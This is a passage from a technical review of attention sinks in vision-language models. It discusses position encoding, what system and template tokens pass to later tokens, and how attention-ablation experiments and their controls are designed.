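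The language model only partly determines how much attention visual sinks receive. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B both build on Qwen3, yet visual sinks hold 66% of the attention within the image in one and 24% in the other. Size also matters, since the figure for Qwen3-VL-2B is only 12%. Ngnawé and colleagues measured the share of images that produced a massive activation on an image token, and found that it differed by up to 87 percentage points between models with the same language model. However, models that shared a base either all produced these activations or all produced none.

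They also found that the text-only model already contains the feed-forward block that writes the massive activation. When they fed that model the image vectors from its vision-language version, the expected image token did not acquire a massive activation. When they instead gave it the vision-language version's vectors from just before the block, the token acquired one for most of the images. The language model supplies the mechanism, and training on images determines whether any image token triggers it.

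### Does position encoding do the work?

Another explanation involves how models represent word order. Nearly all current language models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position before comparing them. The first token, at position zero, is not rotated. In *What Are You Sinking?*, Ruscio (2025) argues that models use sinks as fixed reference points and that position encoding shapes which kind of reference frame forms. In slides on the work, Ruscio calls the unrotated first token a unique and convenient anchor.

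The difficulty is that a rotary score depends only on the distance between two tokens:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \, R_{j-i} \, k_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here *R* is the rotation, and its angle depends only on *j* − *i*. Adding 100 to every position would rotate the first token like any other but leave all the scores unchanged, so the first token's lack of rotation can't by itself explain the attention it receives.

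Experiments suggest that attention sinks don't depend on rotary position encoding (RoPE). *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position in five language models, without a BOS token. The sink did not shrink substantially in any of them. Gu and colleagues trained small models with six position-encoding schemes, including one with no encoding, and sinks appeared in every model. The rotary model had the fewest, with sinks in 18% of heads, compared with 20% in the model with no encoding.

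The most telling test uses a prompt that repeats a single token. In a rotary model, every copy then has the same vector, because attention is averaging identical values. If the rotation of the first position made the sink, the sink should remain. But in Llama-2-7B, the proportion of heads with a sink on the first token dropped from 92% to zero. All the copies had massive activations, and the attention spread out over them.

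GPT-2, an older text model, behaves differently. The largest version still had a sink in 62% of heads with the repeated token, down from 77%. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position directly to the token, so the first copy still differs from the rest. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) shows that the first layer turns the vector for position one into massive activations in the entries that the model's keys and queries respond to most. Position encoding can therefore create a sink in a model of that design, but the LLaVA, Qwen, InternVL and Gemma models all use rotary encoding instead.

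Rotary models still encode where a text begins. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) traces this information to the softmax normalisation, not the rotation, and finds that sinks follow particular tokens rather than positions. Position therefore still matters, but through the causal mask.

Researchers working on vision-language models still use the rotary explanation. In *TokenPenalty*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the concentration of attention on certain image tokens to extreme entries in queries and keys, which they say rotary encoding produces. They cite earlier research for this and don't test it by changing the encoding. They also model attention as decaying with distance, which may help explain why attention to the image fades during a long answer. Such decay can't explain the text sink, because the first token is farthest from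 the answer and would therefore receive the least attention.

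## What information can later tokens read from system and template tokens?

Tokens before the image can pass on only information that is the same for every image, namely the first token's constant vectors and the system message's instructions. Tokens after the image can hold its content, and in a few models a single marker token there passes on most of it. A large attention share therefore means different things depending on whether the token receiving it comes before or after the image.

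### What the causal mask rules out

In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL a photograph of a living room and asked either what sport was on the television or what the cat was doing. When the question came after the image, the causal mask kept the image tokens from attending to it, so their vectors were the same for both questions in every layer (a cosine similarity of 1.000). When the question came first, the similarity fell to 0.825 by the last layer. The mask also keeps system tokens from receiving any information about the image or the question, because they come before both. Gemma-3 partly relaxes the mask by letting the tokens within an image attend to each other in both directions, but text before the image still can't attend to it.

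System tokens can affect the image tokens because the image tokens come later in the sequence. Abhinandan and colleagues compared the image tokens' vectors with and without a system message in front, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.91 in a middle layer. An image token can therefore hold traces of the system message. Some of the difference may come from having a new first token rather than from the message's wording, because when nothing precedes the image, the first token in the sequence is an image token.

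### Instructions in the system message

A system message can contain plenty of information for later tokens to read, unlike the first token, which has no content to pass on. The system prompt in *SAP-Bench* (2025), a test of surgical planning, describes the surgical process, the guidelines and the possible actions. This information is the same for every picture, but a model could hardly plan an operation without it.

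Instructions can also change how well a model uses the picture. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested models on classic visual illusions and on control images without the illusion pattern. Adding a system prompt raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on altered versions of these controls from 15.6% to 55.7%. Twelve of 15 models improved, but most gained much less. Qwen3-VL-8B went from 23.3% to 29.5%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 22.2% to 22.6%. In the usual Qwen format, the prompt starts with the same marker whether or not there is a system message, so the first token can't explain these gains, and the message must have changed what the models did with the image.

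This doesn't show that a stock system message matters. LLaVA-1.5's message asks for helpful, detailed and polite answers, which has little bearing on whether there is a snowboard in the picture. In the closest test of a message without task instructions, Abhinandan and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL-8B with its system message before the image and after it, keeping the question last in both cases. Putting the message first raised accuracy from 33.9% to 35.0% on NaturalBench and from 28.0% to 31.8% on Winoground, two benchmarks that give credit only if the model gets a whole group of related image-text pairs right. Accuracy on POPE rose by 0.2 points.

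This gain, which they describe as small and consistent, could easily be noise. In their main comparison on the same model, the 95% confidence intervals are about ±2 points on NaturalBench, ±4.5 on Winoground and ±0.5 on POPE. Moving the message also changes which token comes first, so even a real gain might have nothing to do with the wording.

### An off-switch

The simplest account is that the first token passes on almost no information. Attending to it effectively turns off a head that has nothing to add, as the previous section described.

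*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a text-only model, that in effect works as an if-else statement. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the BOS token otherwise. In the paper's example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the BOS token has the shortest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and a minimal one elsewhere.

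The attention weight on the BOS token can be informative even when the token itself isn't. For example, if the apostrophe head puts nearly all its weight on the BOS token, the previous token was not an apostrophe.

A sink token's value vector can be close to zero and still account for much of what a head adds, because the sink gets so much of the attention. Suppose the sink's value vector is a tenth as long as an ordinary one, and the sink gets 90% of the attention. Its contribution has a length of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. All the other tokens together contribute at most 0.1 × 1 = 0.10, and less if their value vectors point in different directions. The head's output is small, but about half of it could come from the sink, and the sink's contribution points in the same direction every time.

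### A shared bias

In the second account, this leftover contribution affects later layers. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, studied models that take video and audio as well as text. They start from the previous section's split of a head's output into one part from the sink and another from all the remaining tokens. Since most tokens attend strongly to the sink, they argue, the sink's part acts as a bias that the head adds to every token. This bias gives all the tokens a common direction, which then influences the layers that follow. The sink's value can have this effect despite being short. In the Qwen2.5-Omni model they examined, the sink's key and value were much shorter than those of other tokens, but a few of their entries were larger than the rest.

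"Bias" is a slightly loose term here, because a true bias would be identical for every token. If the sink comes before the image, its value in each head is fixed, but the weight on it varies by token. A layer with 32 heads can therefore add a different mixture of 32 fixed vectors to each token, depending on which of that token's heads attend to the sink. The mixture can reflect the input even though the vectors themselves contain nothing about it.

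Yoo and colleagues tested the account in two ways. In the injection experiment, they removed the causal mask for the sink tokens, from the layer where sinks first appear to the second-to-last layer, so that information about the prompt could flow into them. The sink's head outputs barely changed, and accuracy rose by 0.09 to 0.25 percentage points across two models and two benchmarks. In the rotation experiment, they took the component of each head output at the other tokens that lay along the sink's value vector, added it a second time, and rescaled the output to its original length. Accuracy rose by 0.31, 0.63 and 0.70 points on the three parts of AVHBench, a test of audio-visual hallucination.

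These gains are very small. We can learn little about the bias from the injection result in particular, because the intervention hardly changed the sink's output. More interestingly, the rotation experiment also shifted attention from the sink to the video and audio tokens. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the tokens no longer needed to attend to the sink because they already had its direction. This shift would be good evidence for the account if rotating the outputs in an arbitrary direction didn't have the same effect.

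Yoo and colleagues' full method, OutRo, applies the rotation selectively and removes the mask once. Its largest gain was 2.18 points, for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni on AVHBench. Most of the other gains across three models and seven benchmarks were below one point, even though the team tuned the strength of the rotation for each model.

### A brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues look at the whole network instead of a single head. Each attention layer replaces part of every token's vector with an average of other tokens' values. After enough layers, the vectors become too similar to distinguish. They argue that deep models need a way to limit this mixing, and that attention sinks provide it.

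Their argument starts from how much a small change in one token of the input can affect another token's final vector. For a model with *L* layers, they derive an upper limit:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^{L} \sum_{i \to k_1 \to \dots \to j} \bar a^{(L)}_{j,\,k_{L-1}} \cdots\, \bar a^{(2)}_{k_2,\,k_1}\; \bar a^{(1)}_{k_1,\,i}$$

Here *x* is a token's vector, and *C* limits how much any layer can magnify a change. The sum runs over every route from token *i* to token *j*, with one step per layer. Each factor *ā* is the attention weight for that step, summed over heads, plus a term for staying at the same token. (The derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, although a change in a token would also alter them.)

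If every head gives 90% of its attention to the first token, the attention weights between all other tokens shrink to a tenth of what they would otherwise be, and the influence of one token on another through two attention steps shrinks to a hundredth. Attention to the first token doesn't give later tokens another way to influence each other, because the causal mask prevents the first token from reading them. This makes the first token well suited to limiting how much information spreads between tokens.

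The experiments all used text-only models. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in Gemma 7B's input from "greatest" to "best" and found that the effect spread much further when they removed the BOS token. They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same amount of text, split into pieces of different lengths. Models trained on 128-token pieces hardly formed attention sinks, while those trained on longer pieces formed strong ones. In Llama 3.1, the proportion of heads that give the first token more than 80% of their attention rises from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion.

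The Gemma result is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the BOS token also gives the model an input unlike anything it saw in training, and this alone may explain why changes spread further. When Barbero and colleagues trained small models that always had a BOS token in first position and then left it out, the sink disappeared and the prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed BOS token put its sink on whichever token came first and had a loss of 2.70. The trend with model size also fits the off-switch account, since a larger model could have more specialised heads and leave more of them idle at any moment.

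The off-switch and the brake are close to being the same mechanism at different scales: idle heads are what keeps the tokens from mixing. Both would work best with a value of exactly zero, whereas a shared bias needs a value that isn't zero. Su and colleagues accordingly treat the off-switch and the bias as separate theories in their survey. The small models of Gu and colleagues predicted text equally well with a zero-value sink, which shows that a model can be trained to do without the bias. It doesn't show that an existing vision-language model makes no use of it. (Yoo and colleagues also removed individual heads that attend strongly to the sink, with mixed effects that a later section covers.)

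### Letting the first token see the prompt

Later tokens attend heavily to the first token, even though it contains nothing about the prompt. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu and colleagues try to make better use of this token. While the model processes the prompt, they lift the causal mask for the first token only, in one chosen layer. The first token can then attend to every image and text token, which adds a weighted average of their values to its vector. In later layers, its key and value therefore depend on the prompt, and the model can use them throughout its answer. The method requires no training.

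With the intervention, the first token took in information about its prompt. Zhu and colleagues ran 500 prompts and tried to match each first-token vector to the average vector of the other tokens in the same prompt. They matched up to 97% correctly for Qwen3-VL-8B and 68% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 0.2% by chance. Without the intervention, the first token's vector was nearly the same for every prompt, as expected, because the causal mask stops it from attending to later tokens.

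Accuracy improved modestly. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. BOS Summary uses the same step-by-step prompting as the middle column, so the last column shows what the intervention adds.

| Benchmark | Direct answer | Step by step | Step by step with BOS Summary | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar (general) | 48.07 | 66.67 | 68.07 | 1.40 |
| M3CoT (multi-step reasoning) | 31.79 | 65.92 | 68.08 | 2.16 |
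| POPE (object hallucination) | 89.23 | 88.08 | 89.29 | 1.21 |
| MMBench (general) | 84.08 | 88.38 | 89.05 | 0.67 |
| Average | 63.29 | 77.26 | 78.62 | 1.36 |

On POPE, step-by-step prompting made the model slightly worse than answering directly, and BOS Summary only recovered that loss, so the result isn't evidence of less hallucination. On MMStar, the gain is smaller than the standard deviation between runs (3.6 points for step-by-step prompting and 2.3 for BOS Summary). The best evidence comes from M3CoT, which tests reasoning over several steps, where lasting access to the prompt should help most. The other three vision-language models gained 1.2 to 1.7 points on average over step-by-step prompting.

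It is also unclear whether the gains come from the information in the first token. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the intervention cut attention to that token by 52 percentage points, and nearly all of this attention went to the question and instructions, which might help by itself. In the Gemma models, most of the freed attention went to the image. Zhu and colleagues point to the text-only Llama-3.1-8B, where attention to the first token fell by only 2 percentage points but the average score was 3.6 points higher than with the best competing method. This suggests that the information matters, but about two-thirds of that gain comes from two benchmarks where step-by-step prompting had lowered the score well below that of a direct answer.

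Yoo and colleagues also lifted the mask for sink tokens, but the sink's output barely changed. The results may differ because the two studies chose different layers. Yoo and colleagues started at the layer where sinks first appear, when a token's vector already contains an entry so large that anything added to the vector has little effect. Lifting the mask earlier could let the first token take in the prompt before that entry forms, and might even stop it from forming. That would explain both the successful matching and the large drop in attention. However, Zhu and colleagues chose the layer separately for each model and benchmark, and found that accuracy was nearly the same for layers across much of the network. If the choice of layer were crucial, one would expect a clearer peak.

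The first token's query in the chosen layer is still the same for every prompt, so it can't select information based on the question, only information that is generally useful. Another experiment by Yoo and colleagues suggests that even this general selection helps. They ranked the video and audio tokens by how well they matched the sink's query in an early layer and discarded all but the top 20%. Accuracy on AVHBench rose from 70.91% to 71.38%, whereas discarding tokens at random lowered it.

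So the models don't normally use the heavily attended first token to pass information to later tokens, but they can make some use of it this way without retraining. The small gains suggest that doing so adds little, presumably because later tokens can already attend to the image and question directly.

### Markers after the image

A template token after the image can attend to the whole image. In some models, one such token becomes the main route by which image information reaches the text. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) examined the end-of-image marker, which separates the image from the text that follows. Two of the model families in the study, Chameleon and Emu3, were trained on images and text together from the start and can generate both. The others, including LLaVA-OneVision and Pixtral, build on an existing language model.

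Serra and colleagues set the attention from the text to the end-of-image marker to zero in every head. In a separate run, they set the attention from the text to the image tokens to zero instead. The table shows scores on VQAv2, a question-answering benchmark, and COCO captioning, which is scored by similarity to captions written by people. Each score comes from 2,000 examples.

| Model | Nothing blocked | End-of-image marker blocked | Image tokens blocked |
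|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.25 / 0.04 | 0.40 / 0.27 |
| Emu3 | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.48 / 0.33 | 0.42 / 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.80 / 0.98 | 0.80 / 0.97 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.79 / 0.68 | 0.77 / 0.68 | 0.37 / 0.01 |

In Chameleon-7B, blocking one marker harms performance more than blocking the entire image. The captions become almost useless, and the question-answering score halves. The larger Chameleon-34B shows the same pattern, and its captioning score falls from 0.47 to 0.01. Emu3's captions depend mostly on the marker, but its answers to questions depend more on the image tokens. In LLaVA-OneVision and Pixtral, the marker has almost no effect.

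LLaVA-OneVision's 0.00 on VQAv2 is suspicious. A model without access to the image should still guess some answers correctly, as Pixtral apparently does, scoring 0.37. A score of zero suggests that the intervention disrupted the model's output as a whole rather than just hiding the image. This doesn't affect the finding that blocking the marker alone didn't lower LLaVA-OneVision's score on either task.

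In Chameleon-7B, a token's share of attention is also a poor measure of the information it carries. In the middle and late layers, the last image token gets 66 to 86% of the attention from the text to the image and its marker, several times the marker's share. Yet blocking that token lowers the VQAv2 score only to 0.42. The 32nd image token also stands out in some layers, but blocking it changes nothing. Serra and colleagues found that the end-of-image marker had similar vectors for pictures of the same animal, unlike these two image tokens.

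Swapping the marker's content provides more direct evidence. Serra and colleagues took the marker's vector from a picture of one animal and inserted it while the model processed a picture of a different animal followed by the text "This animal is a". When they made the swap in the most effective layers, Chameleon favoured the animal from the first picture about 90% of the time, and Emu3 did so about 75% of the time. The swap had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

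The marker's role comes from training, and further training can remove it. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples with the marker hidden from the text, Chameleon-7B and Emu3 did nearly as well without it. Serra and colleagues suggest three reasons why the bottleneck forms: these models have to generate images, they don't start from a text-only model, and their image encoders capture local detail more than meaning. None of these reasons applies to LLaVA-1.5, and most of the Qwen and InternVL models discussed so far also start from a language model and only generate text. An end-of-image marker in those models could hold the image's content, but the results for LLaVA-OneVision and Pixtral suggest that the text doesn't depend on it.

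### The last tokens before the answer

The template tokens that open the assistant's turn are different because the model computes its answer from the last of them. How the image's content reaches that token is still an open question, but much of it seems to arrive indirectly. *Parallel Vision Token Scheduling for Fast and Accurate Multimodal LMMs Inference* (2025) summarises earlier research in which visual information moves into the question tokens in the early layers, and the final prediction relies on those text tokens. That would explain why Lin and colleagues could remove the image from LLaVA-1.5 halfway through the network without lowering its score.

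Abhinandan and colleagues tested the last step in Qwen3-VL-8B, on 250 yes/no items. They blocked attention from the last token of the prompt to one part of the prompt at a time, in all layers. When the question came after the image, blocking attention to the image changed nothing, while blocking attention to the question lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 53.2%. The last token therefore didn't need to attend to the image itself. But the model was barely better than chance on these items even without blocking, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

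They attribute the small drop to relay tokens, which are the punctuation and instructions between the question and the answer. These tokens can attend to the question, and the last token can attend to them. Role markers in the same stretch could do the same, though this is an inference from how attention works in general. When they blocked the relay tokens as well, the results were less clear, and the test didn't separate role markers from ordinary words such as "Answer Yes or No".

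Putting the question before the image gives a better idea of what the closing template tokens can do on their own. The question tokens then can't contain anything about the picture, and only the template tokens follow the image. With this order, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy on POPE fell from 87.1% to 50%. Qwen3-VL-8B lost only about 2 points. Its image tokens can now attend to the question, so they may already contain much of the information needed at the last token. In LLaVA-1.5, the template tokens evidently couldn't combine the picture and the question on their own, although the unfamiliar order may partly explain the failure.

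## How can one test whether the attention is needed?

Researchers test whether a model needs its attention to the system tokens by removing that attention and measuring what changes. Because attention weights sum to one, the experimenter must either leave the other weights as they were or increase them so that they sum to one again. These are different tests, and removing the attention may harm the model's performance in only one of them.

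### Editing one row of attention

In this example, one head at one query has 0.70 of its attention on the system tokens, 0.10 on the image and 0.20 on the question. The example leaves out template tokens after the image. The table shows what each edit does to these shares.

| Edit | System | Image | Question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Masking before the softmax | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
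| Zero-ablation after the softmax | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Proportional redistribution | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Transfer from system to question | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Transfer from system to image | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Image boosted fivefold | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Sink's score lowered by 1 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Whole head removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the system tokens receive 0.70 of the attention, the image 0.10 and the question 0.20. Masking sets the system tokens' scores to minus infinity before the softmax, just as the causal mask does for later tokens. The softmax then divides by a smaller sum, so the image's weight rises to 0.10/0.30 and the question's to 0.20/0.30. The first token needs an exception in its own row, because it can attend only to itself. Zero-ablation instead sets the system tokens' weights to zero after the softmax and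 leaves the other weights unchanged, so the row sums to 0.30.

Proportional redistribution, as Chan and colleagues define it, removes the share of a source group *s* and divides it among the recipient groups *R* according to what they already had:

$$a_s \to 0, \qquad a_r \to a_r \left(1 + \frac{a_s}{\sum_{m \in R} a_m}\right) \quad \text{for each group } r \text{ in } R$$

The image's share of attention becomes 0.10 × (1 + 0.70/0.30) = 0.33, the same as with masking. Redistribution and masking have identical effects at that layer if the redistribution covers all the remaining tokens. A pairwise transfer instead gives the whole 0.70 to either the image or the question, which also changes the ratio of image to question attention from 1:2 to 4:1 or 1:9, respectively.

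Boosting increases attention to a chosen group of tokens. *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* (Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi, 2026) multiplies the group's attention weights by a chosen factor, then rescales the row to sum to one. In this example, multiplying the image's weights by five raises its share of attention only 3.6 times after rescaling, and it takes attention from the question as well as from the system tokens.

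Editing the key changes the score by a finite amount. If a single token holds the whole system share *a* and its score falls by Δ, its new share is:

$$a' = \frac{a\,e^{-\Delta}}{a\,e^{-\Delta} + 1 - a}$$

The image and question keep their 1:2 ratio, and a larger Δ brings the edit closer to masking. In *Beyond the Sink Token*, Zhu and colleagues shrink the sink's key by a fraction, which shrinks its score by the same fraction. That lowers attention to the sink only if the score was positive. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the score was negative in 15.5% of the cases they sampled, and in those cases the edit would increase attention to the sink. Their main method shrinks the sink-aligned part of every visible key, which also changes how the image and question tokens compete, so they test a sink-only version separately.

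Deleting the first token from the prompt makes the resulting row hard to predict, because another token takes first place and may become the new sink. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that language models without their BOS token form a sink at the first position within two layers. The row could return to 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20, with a different token receiving the 0.70. Deletion therefore tests whether the model needs that particular token, not whether it needs a sink. Deleting the system message but keeping the first token tests whether the message's wording matters.

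Removing a whole attention head discards what it took from the image and question as well as from the template tokens. The usual method sets the head's output to zero. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits that output into its average over a set of reference inputs and the deviation from that average. Zeroing removes both parts, while mean-ablation replaces the output with the average and so removes only the deviation. If an attention sink adds nearly the same vector for every input, mean-ablation preserves most of its effect. Mean-ablation is also less likely to create activations that never occur in normal use, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026).

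*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removes single heads from three language models and plots the change in accuracy against each head's attention to the BOS token. This can show whether heads with strong sinks matter, but not whether their attention to the sink matters. Yoo and colleagues separately removed two heads with similar sink-attention scores (0.76 and 0.78). Accuracy on one part of AVHBench rose by 0.9 points without the first head and fell by 3.4 points without the second. The heads presumably differed in what they did with the rest of their attention.

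### Whose attention to remove

The experimenter also has to choose which queries each edit applies to. Gupta and colleagues distinguish lazy blocking, which stops only the token being generated from attending to a group, from total blocking, which stops every later token from doing so. With lazy blocking, information from the group can still reach the token being generated through the tokens in between.

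One test is to block the image as the model names a fruit in it. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, accuracy fell from 64.9% to 33.4% with lazy blocking and to 15.0% with total blocking. In the 0.5-billion-parameter version, lazy blocking reduced accuracy more, from 65.1% to 6.4%, compared with 31.1% under total blocking. Under lazy blocking, the smaller model more often denied that there was a fruit or named something from the accompanying maths puzzle. Total blocking therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy more, even though it removes more information.

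The same choice arises for system tokens. If attention to the system message is blocked only for the answer tokens, the message can still influence the answer through the image and question tokens that attended to it earlier.

### Removing the sink or amplifying the head

Let *a* be the system tokens' total share, *v* the weighted average of their values, and *c* the weighted average of the image and question values. The head's output under each condition is:

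$$o_{\text{unedited}} = a\,v + (1-a)\,c, \qquad o_{\text{zero-ablated}} = (1-a)\,c, \qquad o_{\text{redistributed}} = c$$

Zero-ablation changes the output by −*av*, and redistribution changes it by *a*(*c* − *v*). Which edit changes the output less depends on the value of the removed tokens. If *v* is close to *c*, redistribution hardly changes the output, while zero-ablation shrinks it by 70%. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) makes the general point that increasing the remaining weights after removing tokens can reduce the output error even when those tokens held a lot of attention, though it can also increase the error.

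If *v* is close to zero, however, zero-ablation barely changes the head's output, which was already about 0.30*c*. Redistribution raises it to *c*, about 3.3 times as much, while the image and question contribute in the same proportions as before. A gain from redistribution may therefore come from larger head outputs rather than from removing anything harmful. This is an inference from the formulas, not an experimental result.

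Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, derive the same factor for text-only models. They describe 1 − *a* as a gate that controls how much each head contributes. Redistribution sets every gate to 1, so it most amplifies the heads with the most attention on the sink. The output of a head with half of its attention on the sink doubles, while that of a head with 95% on the sink grows 20 times. The average share across heads doesn't show these differences. Two heads with shares of 0.50 and 0.90 average 0.70, which would imply a factor of 3.3 for each, but redistribution within each row amplifies them 2 and 10 times.

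Zero-ablation has the opposite weakness and can miss attention that the model needs. If attention to the sink serves to keep a head's output small, it does so by reducing the head's other attention weights. Zero-ablation leaves those weights small, so the output stays small and the model may answer exactly as before. Attention that the model relies on to suppress a head could therefore count as functionally redundant by Chan and colleagues' definition. Zero-ablation tests only whether the model needs what the sink passes on, while masking and redistribution also test whether it needs the sink to hold attention.

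A sound experiment would separate the removal of the system tokens from the amplification. That takes four conditions, shown here with the weights on system, image and question:

| | Original strength | 3.3 times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| System tokens included | 0.70 / 0.10 / 0.20 (unedited) | 2.33 / 0.33 / 0.67 |
| System tokens removed | 0 / 0.10 / 0.20 (zero-ablation) | 0 / 0.33 / 0.67 (redistribution) |

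Chan and colleagues ran three of the four. In the last quarter of LLaVA-1.5-7B's layers, zero-ablation made little difference and redistribution reduced the yes-bias on most of their benchmarks, which they attribute to increased attention to the image and question. The missing condition is the top right, where the experimenter multiplies the unedited head's output by 1/(1 − *a*). If that reduced the yes-bias just as much, removing the system attention would be unnecessary, and the finding would be that these heads contribute too little. (They mention numerical stability as a reason for redistributing weights instead of rescaling them without making the row sum to one.)

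Zhang, Martin and colleagues report a relevant comparison, though for visual sinks. They spread the attention on these tokens over the remaining image tokens. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention to the object asked about rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy didn't improve. Their key edit, which lets the attention return to the text sink, changed the model's output less than spreading the attention did. This would be expected if spreading attention over the image amplifies the heads' output and returning it to the text sink keeps it small. However, the edits also differ in other ways, so this is suggestive at best.

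### When the sink's value isn't near zero

The factor of 3.3 depends on the assumption that the sink adds almost nothing, which isn't safe for every model. Zhang and colleagues compared the length of the text sink's contribution with the length of the head's full output, at the layer where visual sinks are strongest. In the seven models without sliding-window layers, the contribution was between 0.38 and 0.66 times as long as the full output.

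The direction of the sink's value also matters. *Contribution Weights* (2026) finds that in language models this value tends to point against the other tokens' values, so it cancels part of what they contribute. Suppose *c* has length 1, and the sink's value has length 0.2 and a cosine of −0.5 with *c*. With 70% of the attention on the sink, the head's output has length 0.26, and the sink's contribution is 54% as long as the output. Zero-ablation then lengthens the output to 0.30 and turns it by about 28 degrees. Redistribution turns the output by the same angle but lengthens it to 1, almost four times the original.

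So zero-ablation can be a substantial edit, and finding no change is stronger evidence that the attention isn't needed when a model's sink contributes this much. Comparing zero-ablation with redistribution is valid whatever the sink's value, because their outputs at the first edited layer point in the same direction and differ only in length. The two runs may diverge in later layers because redistribution's amplified output has already changed the tokens' vectors.

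### Controls for a sound test

The first control is the condition missing above, which applies the same amplification but keeps the system tokens. Yoo and colleagues take a related precaution in their rotation experiment. They restore each head's output to its original length, so any effect at that layer comes from the output's changed direction and not from a larger output.

An edit also needs to be compared with another edit of the same size. When Zhu and colleagues change the sink-aligned part of a single key, they also test changes of the same length in random directions. Their accuracy test of the full method is less strict, because it shrinks only the part of each key that lies along the chosen direction. In a key with 128 entries, a random direction captures on average less than 1% of the squared length, so the random edit is tiny and should have little effect whether or not the sink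 direction matters.

The comparison with the average query is more convincing. Queries align more strongly with the average query's direction than with the sink's key, so shrinking the average-query direction makes a larger change. Yet in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, this raised average accuracy by only 2.5 points, compared with 4.6 for the sink direction, so the size of the edit alone doesn't explain the benefit.

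For tokens, an equal-size comparison would remove the same amount of attention from elsewhere, which is hard because no other group holds 70%. Chan and colleagues compare redistributing attention from the system tokens with redistributing it from the question, reasoning that both increase attention to the image. In the example, the first edit raises the image's share from 0.10 to 0.33, but the second raises it only to 0.125 because most of the question's 0.20 goes to the system tokens. The second edit's weaker result could simply reflect this smaller change. Their direct transfer from question to image is a fairer comparison because it raises the image's share to 0.30.

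Setting something to zero isn't automatically neutral either. In Pixtral-12B, image keys generally point away from the text sink. When Zhang and colleagues removed the component along the sink's direction from the keys of randomly chosen image tokens, those tokens' share of attention within the image rose from almost nothing to 56%, so an edit intended to remove sinks had created new ones. Moving a visual sink's component to the median of the image keys avoided the problem, much as mean-ablation replaces a head's output with its average rather than with zero.

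An edit should be tested on several ranges of layers because it can help in one and do harm in another. Chan and colleagues test each quarter of the decoder separately, then the whole decoder. Zhang and colleagues found that their key edit lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy on V\* from 68% to 61% when they applied it in all layers, but only to 65% when they left out the first quarter. A second run of the unedited model scored 66%, so the remaining difference could be noise. Any test of small effects should repeat the unedited run as a control, which takes little extra work.

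Accuracy alone can hide a large change, because new mistakes can cancel out new correct answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report how often the edited and unedited models agree, and the KL divergence between their probabilities for the first token of the answer:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_{y} p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p'(y)}$$

Here *p* and *p*′ are the probabilities before and after the edit, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero only if the probabilities did not change. On a set of questions about high-resolution photographs, InternVL3.5-2B scored 76% both with and without the key edit, yet 13% of its answers changed. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on V\* also stayed the same, but 99% of its answers were unchanged and the divergence was 0.004, which is much better evidence than equal accuracy alone that the edit had little effect on the model.

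Finally, an edit may put the model into a state it never encountered in training. A drop in accuracy may then mean that the model needed the attention, or only that later layers can't handle the edited vectors. Chan and colleagues found that moving more than 30% of a group's attention in all layers tended to make the model collapse. For system tokens with a share of 0.70, moving 30% makes the content 1.7 times as strong in each layer, so the collapse could come from this amplification accumulating across layers.

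One check is to apply the edit to tasks that it shouldn't affect. Chan and colleagues used questions with answers A and B instead of yes and no, and accuracy hardly changed (68.9% before redistribution and 69.3% after). Zhang and colleagues followed two models through reasoning of up to 192 tokens, and the divergence stayed small and didn't grow. For comparison, running the unedited model with different attention software produced a divergence about a tenth as large.

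If a model keeps working after an edit, it is also worth checking where the attention went, because another template token may have become the sink, as in Zhu and colleagues' blocking experiment.

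## What breaks when the attention is removed?

Removing a model's attention sink usually makes the model worse, and sometimes its output becomes nonsense. Performance mostly recovers when another token takes over as the sink, even if that token is only a line break. Models therefore seem to need some token that can absorb attention, not the particular tokens at the start of the prompt. Part of the reported harm comes from the edits themselves, which can put a model into a state it never reaches in normal use.

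### Dropping the first tokens from memory

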